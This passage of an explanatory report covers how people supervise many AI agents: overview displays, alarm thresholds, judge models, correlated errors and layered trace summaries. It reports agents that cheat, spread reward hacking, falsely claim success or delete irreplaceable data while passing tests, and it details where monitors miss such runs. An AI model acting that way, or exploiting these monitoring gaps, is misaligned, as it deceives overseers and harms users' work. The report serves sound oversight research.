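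If the system can check the source itself, it can show whether the information has changed, which is more useful than showing its age. When agent 7 submits its plan, the software could look up pump B again and show "available at 13:20, out of service since 13:35". The supervisor would not have to remember agent 3's note and connect it to agent 7's plan. This works only if the maintenance crew records the change promptly.

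The display should describe a pending decision specifically enough for the operator to judge how urgent it is. Long and colleagues explain ParallelPilot with the example of an agent that is writing data-import software and asks whether the software should stop the import or skip the record when repeated attempts to read a record fail. The card shows this question, so the developer can judge whether it can wait without opening the session. If the card read only "needs attention", the developer would have to open the session to find out.

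### Combining many agents into one picture

Twelve such cards fit on a screen, but 200 do not, so a large display has to combine agents. The rule for combining them determines which problems remain visible. Suppose that each agent counts as either healthy or failing:

| Rule | 12 agents, 1 failing | 200 agents, 4 failing |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 92% healthy | 98% healthy |
| Worst case | Red | Red |
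| Count by state | 11 working, 1 blocked | 196 working, 4 blocked |

If one of twelve agents is failing and the other eleven are healthy, the average is 92%, so a display that turns green at 90% shows the group as green. The larger the group, the less a single failure lowers the average, even if that agent has the most important job. The average can also rise if the failing agent crashes and stops sending data. If the program averages only the agents that still report, the figure goes from 92% to 100%. Silent agents should therefore stay in the calculation and never count as healthy.

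A worst-case rule gives the whole group the state of its worst member. This works well for the twelve agents, because a red signal is uncommon and tells the supervisor to look. But suppose that each agent is in trouble 2% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is in trouble at a given moment is:

12 agents: 1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 22%

200 agents: 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

With 200 agents, the signal would be red almost all the time, and it would look the same whether one agent was failing or fifty. Operators would soon learn to ignore it. The signal would be red only 22% of the time if each agent were in trouble about 0.12% of the time, but most agents are likely to be far less reliable than that.

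One solution is to apply the worst-case rule to smaller groups. If the display divides the 200 agents into 20 groups of ten, each group is red about 18% of the time, so three or four of the 20 tiles are typically red. The operator can see where the trouble is and notice when it spreads. Counts by state are useful next to the tiles, but they do not show which agent is blocked, for how long or how much it matters.

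If the display groups agents that share a login or a database, a fault in that shared resource turns one tile completely red instead of looking like many unrelated problems. Grouping agents by project makes it easier to see which deadline is at risk, so an operator may want to switch between the two groupings.

Designers of industrial control rooms solve a similar problem with a hierarchy of screens. Honeywell's *Effective Use of Large Screen Technology Using Visual Thesaurus* (2013) describes four levels. The first is an overview of the critical variables in everything the operator is responsible for, and it has its own display so that the operator can still see it while examining a detail. The second level summarizes each major process area, the third shows each piece of equipment, and the fourth shows selected details. For AI agents, the four levels could be all agents, a group of agents,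 a single agent, and that agent's trace.

### Muted displays

In many control rooms, screens show pumps and valves in bright red and green even when everything is normal. Many designers now recommend grey screens where only abnormal values appear in strong colours. A post on ISA Interchange, the blog of the International Society of Automation, adds that a display should show each value in relation to what is good. A figure such as "50 minutes old" means little unless the operator knows whether the limit is 15 minutes or a day.

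The most impressive numbers for this style come from an ethylene plant in North America. The *Q3 2025 Issue* of PTQ (2025), a trade magazine for oil refining, compares operators who had traditional displays with others who had "advanced" ones. Operators with the advanced displays detected 48% of abnormal situations before an alarm, versus 10% for the others. They dealt with 96% of all the situations successfully, versus 70%, and took 10.6 minutes on average, versus 18.1.

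But the comparison does not show how much the muted colours contributed. Chemical Processing's *ASM Outperforms Traditional Interface* (2006) explains that 10 of the operators worked in one unit of the plant and 11 in another, and each group used the interface it had known for years. The groups could have differed in skill or training. The newer interface also had several windows instead of one.

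In a more controlled experiment at Idaho National Laboratory, *Evaluation of Control Room Interface Designs to Support Modernization*, Le Blanc, Kovesdi and colleagues (2017) showed nuclear plant operators still pictures of a waste-treatment system and asked them questions about it. Ten operators completed the study. Each saw some versions with red and green pumps and valves and others with white and grey ones. Some versions also used muted colours to distinguish the liquids in the pipes. When an alarm occasionally appeared, the operators had to respond to it instead of answering the question.

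The operators missed fewer alarms with the grey pumps and valves, but they did not detect alarms any faster. For simple questions about a single valve, red and green made them faster but less accurate. For harder questions, such as what would happen to a tank if a certain valve opened, they were fastest with grey valves and coloured pipes. Le Blanc and colleagues therefore recommended using colour sparingly. They also pointed out that the coloured pumps and valves used the same red as the alarms. Part of the improvement may have come from reserving red for alarms, which designers can do without making the whole screen grey.

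A later article from the same laboratory, *Evaluation of color in digital nuclear power plant control room displays*, reaches a more cautious conclusion. The familiar colours gave small advantages in simple tasks and none in complex ones, and there was no strong evidence for or against any colour scheme. Designers of agent displays therefore have good reason to reserve the alarm colour for problems, but the rest of the palette may matter little.

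A muted screen also has a risk that these experiments did not test. If a display uses the same grey for "healthy" and "no data", an agent that has lost its connection looks healthy. Agents that send no data need their own visible mark.

### Drawing the limits of safe operation

Highlighting deviations helps only if somebody has decided in advance what counts as a deviation. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed ecological interface design around 1990 to help operators handle problems that nobody anticipated. Designers work out what the system is for and which physical laws and limits constrain it, then draw those constraints on the screen.

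A conventional screen for a water tank shows the inflow, the outflow and the level as three numbers. An ecological one might draw the change in level that the flows should produce next to the actual change. If the tank leaks, the two differ, and the operator can see that water is going missing even if there is no alarm for leaks and all three numbers are within their normal ranges.

Lau, Jamieson and colleagues tested the idea with six licensed nuclear crews in a realistic simulator (*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, 2008). Each crew worked through six scenarios using traditional displays, an improved version of these, and ecological displays. Plant procedures covered the faults in only three of the scenarios. An expert scored the operators' actions against solutions prepared beforehand.

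The ecological displays had a marked advantage only when operators were monitoring the plant before the first alarm, while a fault that no procedure covered was developing. In other situations the differences were negligible. The displays did not help after the alarm, although the theory predicted that they would. Lau and colleagues suggest that operators were by then mostly carrying out actions, using controls that were the same on every display. The analysis covers only one operator in each crew, because the ecological displays showed only the turbine side of the plant. The researchers also adjusted the scores statistically for workload.

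*Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) describes similar benefits in other fields, including better fault diagnosis with an ecological display for the petrochemical industry. The advantage that Lau and colleagues found would be valuable with AI agents, because their mistakes are hard to list in advance. In the invented plant, a timeline could show pump B's availability as a bar that ends at 13:35 and mark the planned switch at 15:00. The supervisor would see the conflict without knowing how agent 7 reads its data.

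Software has no law of conservation, so designers would have to find other constraints to display. For example, a task cannot start before the result it depends on exists, and two agents should not edit the same file at once. ParallelPilot shows both constraints in its planning view. It would be much harder to show whether the code does what the user wanted, so an ecological display can cover only part of what can go wrong with a coding agent.

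### Showing what an agent does, why and what it expects

The displays described so far show what state an agent is in but little of its reasoning. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory developed a model of what else an agent should reveal, called Situation-Awareness-based Agent Transparency. It has three levels, which largely follow Endsley's levels of situation awareness. Cha and colleagues describe them in detail:

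| Level | What the agent shows | Example for agent 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its goal, plan and progress | Plan to switch cooling to pump B at 15:00, complete |
| 2 | Its reasons and the constraints it considered | Chose pump B because it was available at 13:20 |
| 3 | The result it expects, with uncertainty and possible errors | Normal cooling after the switch, provided that pump B starts |

A tile that shows only the first level would not help the supervisor find the mistake. The second level includes the outdated reading, and the third includes the assumption that will fail.

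*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the model by having people direct several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. In three of every eight missions, information from outside the agent made the recommended plan the wrong one. People chose better when the agent explained more, and neither their workload nor their response time increased.

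*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) reviews 17 experiments and concludes that transparency is promising for awareness and performance and does not add to mental workload when people respond to an agent's proposals or supervise agents. The results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well designers had built the extra information into the main display.

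This may not hold for someone who supervises many language-model agents. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, people considered one pair of plans at a time. If twelve agents each displayed their reasons and expectations, the text would fill the screen, and much of it would be irrelevant at any given moment. An overview could show the first level for every agent and the other two only for agents with a pending decision.

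A language model's explanations may also be less trustworthy. The software in such experiments could be built to display the factors that determined its recommendation, but a language model writes its explanation as text, which may not reflect what drove its choice. Level 2 information is most reliable when it comes from the log, as the time of the pump reading does.

### ParallelPilot and what it changed

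The most detailed test of an overview display for AI agents so far is the ParallelPilot experiment, which Long and colleagues at Microsoft Research ran in August 2026. Sixteen Microsoft developers each worked on one small software project with the tool and another without it. Half used the tool first, and the researchers also varied which project they did with it.

Each project had six tickets, which are short written requests for a change to the software, and developers had 20 minutes to complete them. Some tickets depended on each other or involved the same file. Without ParallelPilot, the developers could still open several agent sessions, ask the coding assistant for a plan and keep notes. The main results were:

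| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 | Yes |
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 | Yes |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 | Yes |
| "Tracking every agent took mental effort" | 4.63 | 2.75 | Yes |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 | Yes |
| Had a clear picture of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 | Yes |
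| Knew what each agent was working on | 4.00 | 5.06 | Borderline |
| Interventions redirected the agent | 3.94 | 4.13 | No |
| Felt in control | 3.94 | 4.31 | No |
| Trusted the output | 4.50 | 4.69 | No |

The first three rows come from records of what developers did, and the other rows are their ratings from 1 to 7. Tickets per minute rose by 63%, which is a large increase. Fourteen of the 16 developers finished all six tickets with the tool, compared with eight without it, and 14 preferred it to their usual setup.

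However, the display may not account for most of the improvement. ParallelPilot also analysed the tickets, warned about conflicts, divided the work among agents and wrote their starting instructions, and the study tested all of these features together. Developers who finished every ticket in both conditions saved about 1.3 minutes before they launched the first agent and 2.2 minutes afterwards. A good plan could explain part of the second saving too, since well-divided work needs less attention later. The increase in the number of agents may also come from the plan, because the tool's default is to use three.

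The rating for noticing agents rose more than almost any other. This suggests that the display works as an overview, but the rating measures only what people felt they noticed. Recording how long each agent waited for an answer would have given stronger evidence and allowed a comparison with the waits that Cummings and Mitchell measured.

Developers' sense of overall progress improved much more than their sense of what each agent was doing. The second improvement narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. One developer described paying less attention to individual agents and more to the whole. That is a sensible way to supervise many agents, but it leaves a person less prepared to step in when one goes wrong.

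This may be why developers did not feel more in control. Without the dashboard, some of them refreshed their memory of each session when they switched to it and worked out how far the agent had got. The dashboard made that effort unnecessary, and one developer spoke of "giving up my internal representation". Another said they tended to keep moving forward and ask the agents fewer questions. These comments fit the older research on people who are out of the loop. But the ratings did rise slightly, and a sample of 16 is too small to rule out a modest improvement in control.

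The most important limitation is that nobody had to review the code. The researchers checked that completed tickets corresponded to real changes in the software, but they did not test how well developers could find mistakes. When asked which setup made the agents' output easier to verify, nine developers saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot, and three chose working without it. In a real project, developers might use the time they save on tracking to review code more carefully, or the extra code might go unread for longer.

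Twenty minutes is also short enough for a developer to remember much of what each agent is doing. *Managing Multi-Agent Research Systems* (Kitano, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer deployment of six weeks, with a dashboard for overseeing three research agents working at the same time. According to Long and colleagues, the amount of information still overwhelmed users, and the researchers responded by sorting the agents' traces into categories. An overview may therefore need to organise the agents' work even when there are only a few agents.

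## Flags that pick out the agents needing attention

A status display shows which agents have stopped, crashed or asked a question, but an agent working from a false assumption appears as "working" and later as "finished". *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct.

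A flag can come from a written rule, a comparison with normal runs, a second model that reads the trace, or the agent itself. Agent 7 in the invented plant, whose plan relied on an outdated reading of pump B, would escape most of them:

| Source of the flag | What it uses | Would it flag agent 7? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The log and a written condition | Yes, if somebody wrote a rule about equipment whose status has changed |
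| Deviation | The run and a profile of normal runs | Probably not, because each step is routine |
| Model as judge | The trace and the task | Only if it also receives the maintenance record |
| Request for help | What the agent has noticed | No, because nothing has contradicted its reading |

### Fixed rules

A rule checks the log for a written condition, such as a refund without an earlier eligibility check. Rules take little compute, and the operator can see exactly why one raised a flag.

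*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested eight such rules on runs by a scripted customer-service agent. The agent handled each case correctly, and a program then inserted a single fault, of one of six types, into copies of its runs. The rules caught every fault of four types, including refunds of the wrong amount, and flagged none of 100 correct runs. They missed every fault of the other two types. In one, the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy, which no rule covered. In the other, the agent's reply contained an invented promise, and the rules did not examine the reply.

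Mohammadi later wrote a rule that required the steps in the right order. On the scripted runs, it caught all 50 faults of the first kind with no false alarms. But when a real agent did the work, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original rules had passed. A real agent does not follow a script, so a rule strict enough to catch a skipped step can also flag harmless variations.

Rules are especially bad at catching actions that are harmful only in context. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, and a keyword scan missed 77% of them. In one run the disk was full, so the agent deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The run still passed its final test. A rule against deleting directories would have caught this, but it would also have flagged every routine clean-up.

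### Deviation from normal runs

A program can also build a profile of normal runs and flag any run that differs from it. *TraceAegis* (2025) builds its profile from the tools an agent calls, their inputs and outputs, and their order. Software can collect this data from network logs, without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning. The profile can reveal problems that nobody wrote a rule for, such as an agent suddenly calling a payment tool forty times.

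With this method, one bad step can disappear among many good ones. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) describes an attempt that turned each step into a list of numbers representing its meaning, averaged the lists over the run and looked for outliers. It scored below 0.70 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of bad runs caught with the share of flags that are correct. The software runs that Rahman and colleagues studied had 28 steps on average, and one bad step in a run of that length would contribute less than 4% of the averaged list.

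An unusual run may also come from a new kind of task rather than a mistake, and a mistake that agents make all the time looks normal. A program that learns from labelled failures avoids part of this problem. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, trained one to find false successes, such as a customer-service agent reporting a refund that the database had no record of. The 10% of runs that the program rated most suspicious included 72% of the false successes. But part of what it had learned was the vocabulary of its field, and it became much less accurate when Advani moved it between airline and retail tasks.

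### A second model as judge

A language model can read the trace and judge whether the run went wrong. It needs no list of possible faults, but its accuracy depends heavily on what it reads and how it is instructed. In Mohammadi's test, a judge given only the customer's request and the agent's reply flagged 33% of the correct runs. When a fault left the reply unchanged, it flagged the faulty run as often as the correct one, so its flags didn't distinguish between them. The same model, told to check every step, caught all 200 of these faults and flagged no correct runs, but it still missed most of the invented promises.

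Those runs were short and their faults artificial. The six models that Rahman and colleagues tested on longer runs with natural mistakes did considerably worse. On software tasks, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failed runs, but about two in five of its flags were false. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32%. Newer models may do better. The best of the six found the exact step of the first mistake in 27% of the failed software runs, so an operator who follows a flag may reach the right run but start reading in the wrong place. The researchers also trained a much smaller model on labelled mistakes, and it located mistakes better than the large models did.

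Advani found that judges mistook a confident closing message for evidence of success. With 10% of runs flagged, the best judge caught 13% of the false successes, while the trained program caught 72%. Giving judges the full task specification did not help.

A judge can also notice a problem without alerting anyone. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied test conversations with a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. The judge wrote a note about a possible bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Its scoring form had no category for mistakes in the shopping cart or the order confirmation, so 113 of the 114 notes about such mistakes were filed under "brand voice". The automatic gate did not use the form and was triggered only by crashes, missing responses and a few fixed checks, and none of the 125 notes produced a flag.

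### The agent's own request for help

An agent's questions are the easiest flags to detect, but an agent can report only what it has noticed. Rahman and colleagues found that when nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their own first mistake in about one run in seven.

Agents do not reliably report even visible failures. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) tested how six models reported on 100 tasks in which something had already gone wrong. By default, 22.8% of responses falsely claimed success. Instructions to be transparent reduced this to 9.3%, and a policy of structured evidence reporting reduced it to 0.8%. Such a policy adds little overhead and seems well worth adopting. It would not have helped with agent 7, because that agent's log contained no failure for it to report.

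### Hits, misses and false alarms

Judges and deviation programs often give each run a score, and the designer chooses a threshold above which a run gets a flag. A bad run above the threshold is a hit, and one below it is a miss. A good run above the threshold is a false alarm. A lower threshold catches more bad runs but also flags more good ones. Catching more bad runs while flagging fewer good ones requires a better detector.

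The share of flags that are real also depends on the base rate, the share of all runs that are bad. If *b* is the base rate, *h* the share of bad runs caught and *f* the share of good runs flagged, then:

share of flags that are real = *b* × *h* ÷ (*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models, listed very different cheating rates for two new models. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, averaged over 25 scenarios. Suppose that a detector catches 90% of bad runs and flags 5% of good ones. For 1,000 runs at each base rate, the results are:

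| | Base rate 0.8% | Base rate 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 8 | 80 |
| Hits | 7.2 | 72 |
| Misses | 0.8 | 8 |
| False alarms | 49.6 | 46 |
| All flags | 56.8 | 118 |
| Share of flags that are real | 13% | 61% |

With the better-behaved model, about 7 of 57 flags are real, compared with 72 of 118 for the other model. The detector is the same in both cases, but an operator would probably think it much worse in the first.

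Both rates come from test scenarios, so operators can't use them to predict what their own agents will do in ordinary use. Estimates can differ greatly even within one field. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) found cheating in 37.1% of the successful runs on a set of hacking exercises, while earlier audits of similar exercises had found it in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs. With the detector above, 5% of flags would be correct if the rate of cheating were 0.3%, and 91% if it were 37.1%.

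When bad runs are rare, the false-alarm rate matters most. If 0.8% of runs are bad, catching every one would raise the share of flags that are correct only from 13% to 14%. To make half of the flags correct, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.7%.

The designer can get part of the way by raising the threshold, at the price of more misses. If the scores of good and bad runs follow two bell curves of equal width, the same detector could produce any of these results:

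| Threshold | Bad runs caught | Good runs flagged | Real flags at 0.8% | Real flags at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 20% | 8 of 206 (4%) | 78 of 262 (30%) |
| Medium | 90% | 5% | 7 of 57 (13%) | 72 of 118 (61%) |
| High | 73% | 1% | 6 of 16 (37%) | 58 of 68 (86%) |

At a base rate of 8%, raising the threshold from medium to high gives the operator 50 fewer flags, but the number of missed runs rises from 8 to 22. The higher threshold is worth using if the missed runs produced untidy reports, but not if they deleted databases.

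Published results for judges also depend on how many of the test runs failed. In the software runs that Rahman and colleagues used to test judges, just over half had failed, and GPT-5.5's results imply that it flagged about 55% of the correct runs. If only 8% of the runs had failed, about 12% of its flags would have been on failed runs, instead of 61%. Three quarters of the computer-use runs had failed, and the best judge reached an F1 of 0.88 on them. A program that flagged every run would have scored 0.86.

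A small test with no false alarms is weak evidence too. Mohammadi's judge flagged none of 100 correct runs, which is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs were bad, as few as 55% of flags could be correct. A team also can't safely measure a judge on one agent and apply the result to another, because a judge's error rates can depend on the traces it reads, as *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) explains.

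Missed problems are the hardest part to measure, since nobody looks at a run without a flag. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested its cheating detector on examples that people had found by hand. It treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds.

### What false alarms do to people

People respond less to alarms that are usually false, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, gave students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About 90% of participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were real. If 13% of flags were real, an operator who did the same and couldn't tell real flags from false ones would check about 13% of them, including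 about one of the seven real ones.

False alarms may do more damage than misses. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had people track a target while an automated aid monitored a system. An aid prone to false alarms harmed their overall performance more than one prone to misses. It made them less inclined to act on an alarm or to trust the aid when it was silent.

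Frequent false alarms do not always lead people to ignore real ones. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed about 500 collision warnings at five American control centres. Nearly half were false, but controllers at centres with more false warnings were no more likely to ignore real ones. Controllers can check a warning on the radar screen they are already watching, whereas an operator who has to open a long trace to check a flag has a much stronger reason to skip it.

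The problem can be severe in hospitals. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded more than 2.5 million alarms from 461 intensive-care patients in 31 days, including 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Of the 12,671 abnormal-heart-rhythm alarms they checked, 89% were false. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at work in a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly when many alarms in the previous two hours had needed no action. Busy periods might explain part of that delay.

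In computer security, alarms are often accurate but unimportant. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) asked analysts in security centres about their alarms and found that many supposed false positives were real events with a legitimate explanation. The same will be true of many flags on AI agents. A flag that reads "Agent deleted 400 files" may be correct, but the user may have asked for the deletion.

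### Alarm floods and their limits

A single fault in an industrial plant can set off hundreds of alarms. In the last 11 minutes before a 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators received 275 alarms. The process industries have since set limits on how many alarms one person should get.

The American standard ISA-18.2 classes about six alarms an hour as very likely acceptable and about 12 as the most an operator can manage over time. It defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes. EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users, classes fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes of a disturbance as manageable and more than 100 as excessive. These figures come largely from industrial experience and are based on the assumption that each alarm requires a response. Under ISA-18.2, an alarm that requires no action should not exist.

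If the 1,000 runs in the example finish during an eight-hour shift, the 57 flags come to seven an hour, which is within the limit of 12, and the 118 flags come to 15. But if each flag takes five minutes to check, 57 flags take almost five hours and 118 take nearly ten, which is longer than the shift. Limits for AI agents should therefore account for checking time as well as the number of flags.

### Making flags more useful

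A graded flag shows how likely a problem is. With the high and medium thresholds above and a base rate of 0.8%, a display could mark 16 runs as "likely" and another 41 as "possible". About 37% of the "likely" runs would have real problems, compared with only 3% of the "possible" ones, so an operator with limited time could check the "likely" runs first.

In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) compared graded alarms with on-off alarms for people who were also working on another task. With graded alarms, people trusted the system more and did better at both tasks. However, the labels need to change when the base rate does. At a base rate of 8%, about 27% of the "possible" flags would be real, so ignoring them would be a mistake.

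A display should group flags by cause, because one mistake by an agent often leads to more. In the software runs that Rahman and colleagues analysed, a step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. If every bad step raised a flag, the operator would see many flags that were only consequences of an earlier mistake. Control rooms suppress alarms that follow from a known event, such as a low-flow alarm after somebody has deliberately stopped a pump. For agents, the simplest equivalent is one flag per run that points to the earliest suspicious step. Since judges often misidentify that step, the operator should be able to open the suppressed flags, and a second, unrelated fault should raise its own flag.

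Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, connected agents in networks of 256 and found that 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. With the detector from the example, 93% of the flags on the first group would be correct, but only 27% of those on the second. A flag on one agent is therefore a good reason to check the agents that share its messages. Catching a cheat may not stop it from spreading, because 34% of agents still cheated after seeing one that an AI reviewer had rejected. Removing it from the shared record would be safer.

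Language models might do some of the grouping. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, notes that control-room operators often read many alarms together as a pattern and suggests that a model could help filter them. Bye leaves open whether a model would be accurate enough, and a filter that hides an important alarm may be worse than showing operators too many.

**Ranking by harm.** The most conspicuous flag is often not the most important. An agent that fails the same test 20 times fills the screen with errors but may do no damage, while one that deletes the wrong directory can still report success. Rahman and colleagues found that 75% of unsafe actions were irreversible, and that in 97% the agent did not acknowledge any risk.

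A better way to rank flags is to multiply the chance that each one is real by the harm if it is. A 60% chance of a formatting error that takes ten minutes to fix is an expected loss of six minutes. A 5% chance of losing 120 hours of work is an expected loss of six hours, so the operator should look at it first. Under ISA-18.2, priorities also depend on how much time is left to respond, and only about 5% of alarms should have high priority. Agent 7's plan would rank high because of its 15:00 deadline, even though nothing in its log looks alarming. Harm is difficult to estimate for open-ended work, but even a rough division into reversible and irreversible actions would help.

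**Making sure that somebody acts.** *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 31% of them, something had flagged a deviation, but no response removed the error. The sample contained only failures, so it leaves out runs that a flag saved, but it does show that flagging a problem to another agent doesn't guarantee a repair. A flag sent to a person needs someone responsible for it and a record of what happened next, and its urgency should determine whether it may interrupt them.

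### When every agent makes the same mistake

A program that compares agents with each other cannot flag a mistake they all make. If all twelve agents in the plant worked from the 13:20 reading, they would agree that pump B was available, and the program would flag any agent that checked again. Comparing the agents with last week's runs would help only if the mistake was new.

A second model does not solve this if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, versus the one third expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and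 warns that it could weaken AI oversight just as people come to depend on that oversight more.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the problem as a formula. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the share of false claims that both accept is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

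Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, 4% of false claims would get past both. With a correlation of 0.3, 8.8% would. Reducing the correlation to 0.2 lowers this to 7.2%, but keeping it at 0.3 and halving both error rates lowers it to 3.7%. Choosing a more accurate judge can therefore help more than choosing one whose errors are less correlated with the other's.

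Experiments by Gorbett and colleagues support the same conclusion. They paired 15 models and had both models in each pair evaluate the same claims. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but hardly changed how many false claims both models accepted. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that both accepted were false. The claims were short statements, and nobody has shown that the figures are similar for agent traces.

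A supervisor can detect some shared errors without knowing the truth. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. A supervisor could test two judges in the same way with "pump B is available" and "pump B is out of service". But if both judges have only the 13:20 reading, they will consistently accept the first claim and reject the second, and the check will not reveal the error. To catch it, the system has to consult the maintenance record, or a person has to read some of the unflagged runs.

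## How agents' work is condensed into summaries

A flag points the operator to a run, but the run's trace is usually too long to read. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that the trace of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure. Reading that much would take more than five hours, so operators need a summary. A summary of many agents' work is often built from other summaries.

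### From a trace to one paragraph

For twelve agents with traces of 100,000 tokens each, the steps and sizes might be:

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Cut each trace into segments | 100,000 tokens | 10 segments of 10,000 tokens |
| Summarise each segment | 10,000 tokens | 200 tokens |
| Combine the segment summaries into a run summary | 2,000 tokens | 200 tokens |
| Combine the run summaries into a group summary | 2,400 tokens | 100 tokens |

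An operator could read the group summary in about 20 seconds and all twelve run summaries in under eight minutes. But the group summary contains only one token for every 12,000 in the traces.

Splitting a trace into segments can separate a fact from its later use. Agent 7 read pump B's status 50 minutes before it finished its plan, so the two events would probably fall into different segments. If the earlier segment's summary includes "pump B available" but not the time of the reading, a model given only the summaries cannot recover that time.

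*CyberEvolver* (2026), a system in which cybersecurity agents improve themselves as they work, includes several precautions against such losses. The model that summarises a segment also gets a preview of the segment before it. Its summary keeps the step numbers, which a program uses to merge the segment summaries. If the model skipped a step, the program inserts a placeholder to show the gap. The program also adds the original text of observations that the model marks as important.

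The group summary requires a different kind of judgement, because the model has to decide which of the twelve runs matter and how they affect each other. This is also the first step in which the model processes agent 7's plan and agent 3's note about the maintenance work together.

### Layered summaries in use

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic has used layered summaries to look for misuse of a feature that lets its model Claude operate a computer. A model first condenses each interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred tokens covering what the user wanted and any real-world results. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one prompt, and a model combines them into a usage summary, typically for a single user.

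The second layer can reveal patterns that no single interaction shows. For example, a single request to click a button may be part of a website test or of a scheme to defraud advertisers with fake clicks. The usage summary also cites representative interactions, and the model assigns a harm rating that helps staff decide what to review.

To check the first layer, staff compared summaries with the original interactions. They rated 96% of the summaries as at least "mostly" accurate and 98% as at least "mostly" complete. These are good results, although a "mostly" rating allowed minor flaws and the raters worked for the company that built the system.

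Sumers and colleagues give no comparable figures for the second layer, which is harder to check because it contains more inferences. Reviewers read the usage summary first and, if they agreed that it suggested misuse, read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. They found the summaries highly reliable. But this procedure is much better at catching false accusations than misuse that a summary left out, because reviewers had no reason to read further when a summary suggested no misuse.

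*Insights Generator*, by Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026), describes another way to produce the top layer. Some agents read a sample of traces and propose patterns, and others test each pattern on every trace. The report includes only confirmed patterns, with their frequency and the traces that show them. In one example, the code ran without errors but used the wrong mathematical model in 94 of 112 failed runs that involved Python.

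Testing against all traces prevents a few striking cases from being mistaken for a general pattern, but it does not help with problems that never appear in the sample. If a problem affects 1% of runs, a random sample of 20 will miss it 82% of the time.

Manglik and colleagues also gave reports to software engineers who were trying to improve an agent that edits spreadsheets. The agent originally passed 27% of its tests. Six engineers who used these reports raised the pass rate to 57% on average, while six who used reports from a simpler system raised it to 43%. But twelve experts rated individual findings from the two systems almost equally (4.25 and 4.22 out of 5), so rating statements one at a time may miss much of what makes a summary useful. An analysis cost about $44 and took 48 minutes on average, which makes the method better suited to periodic review than to a live display.

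### How omissions add up

A layer that sees only the summaries below it cannot restore what they left out. If each of three layers keeps 90% of the rare but important items that reach it, the share that reaches the operator is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73%

| Kept at each layer | After one layer | After two layers | After three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 73% |
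| 80% | 80% | 64% | 51% |

To deliver 90% of the items through three layers, each layer would have to keep about 96.5%.

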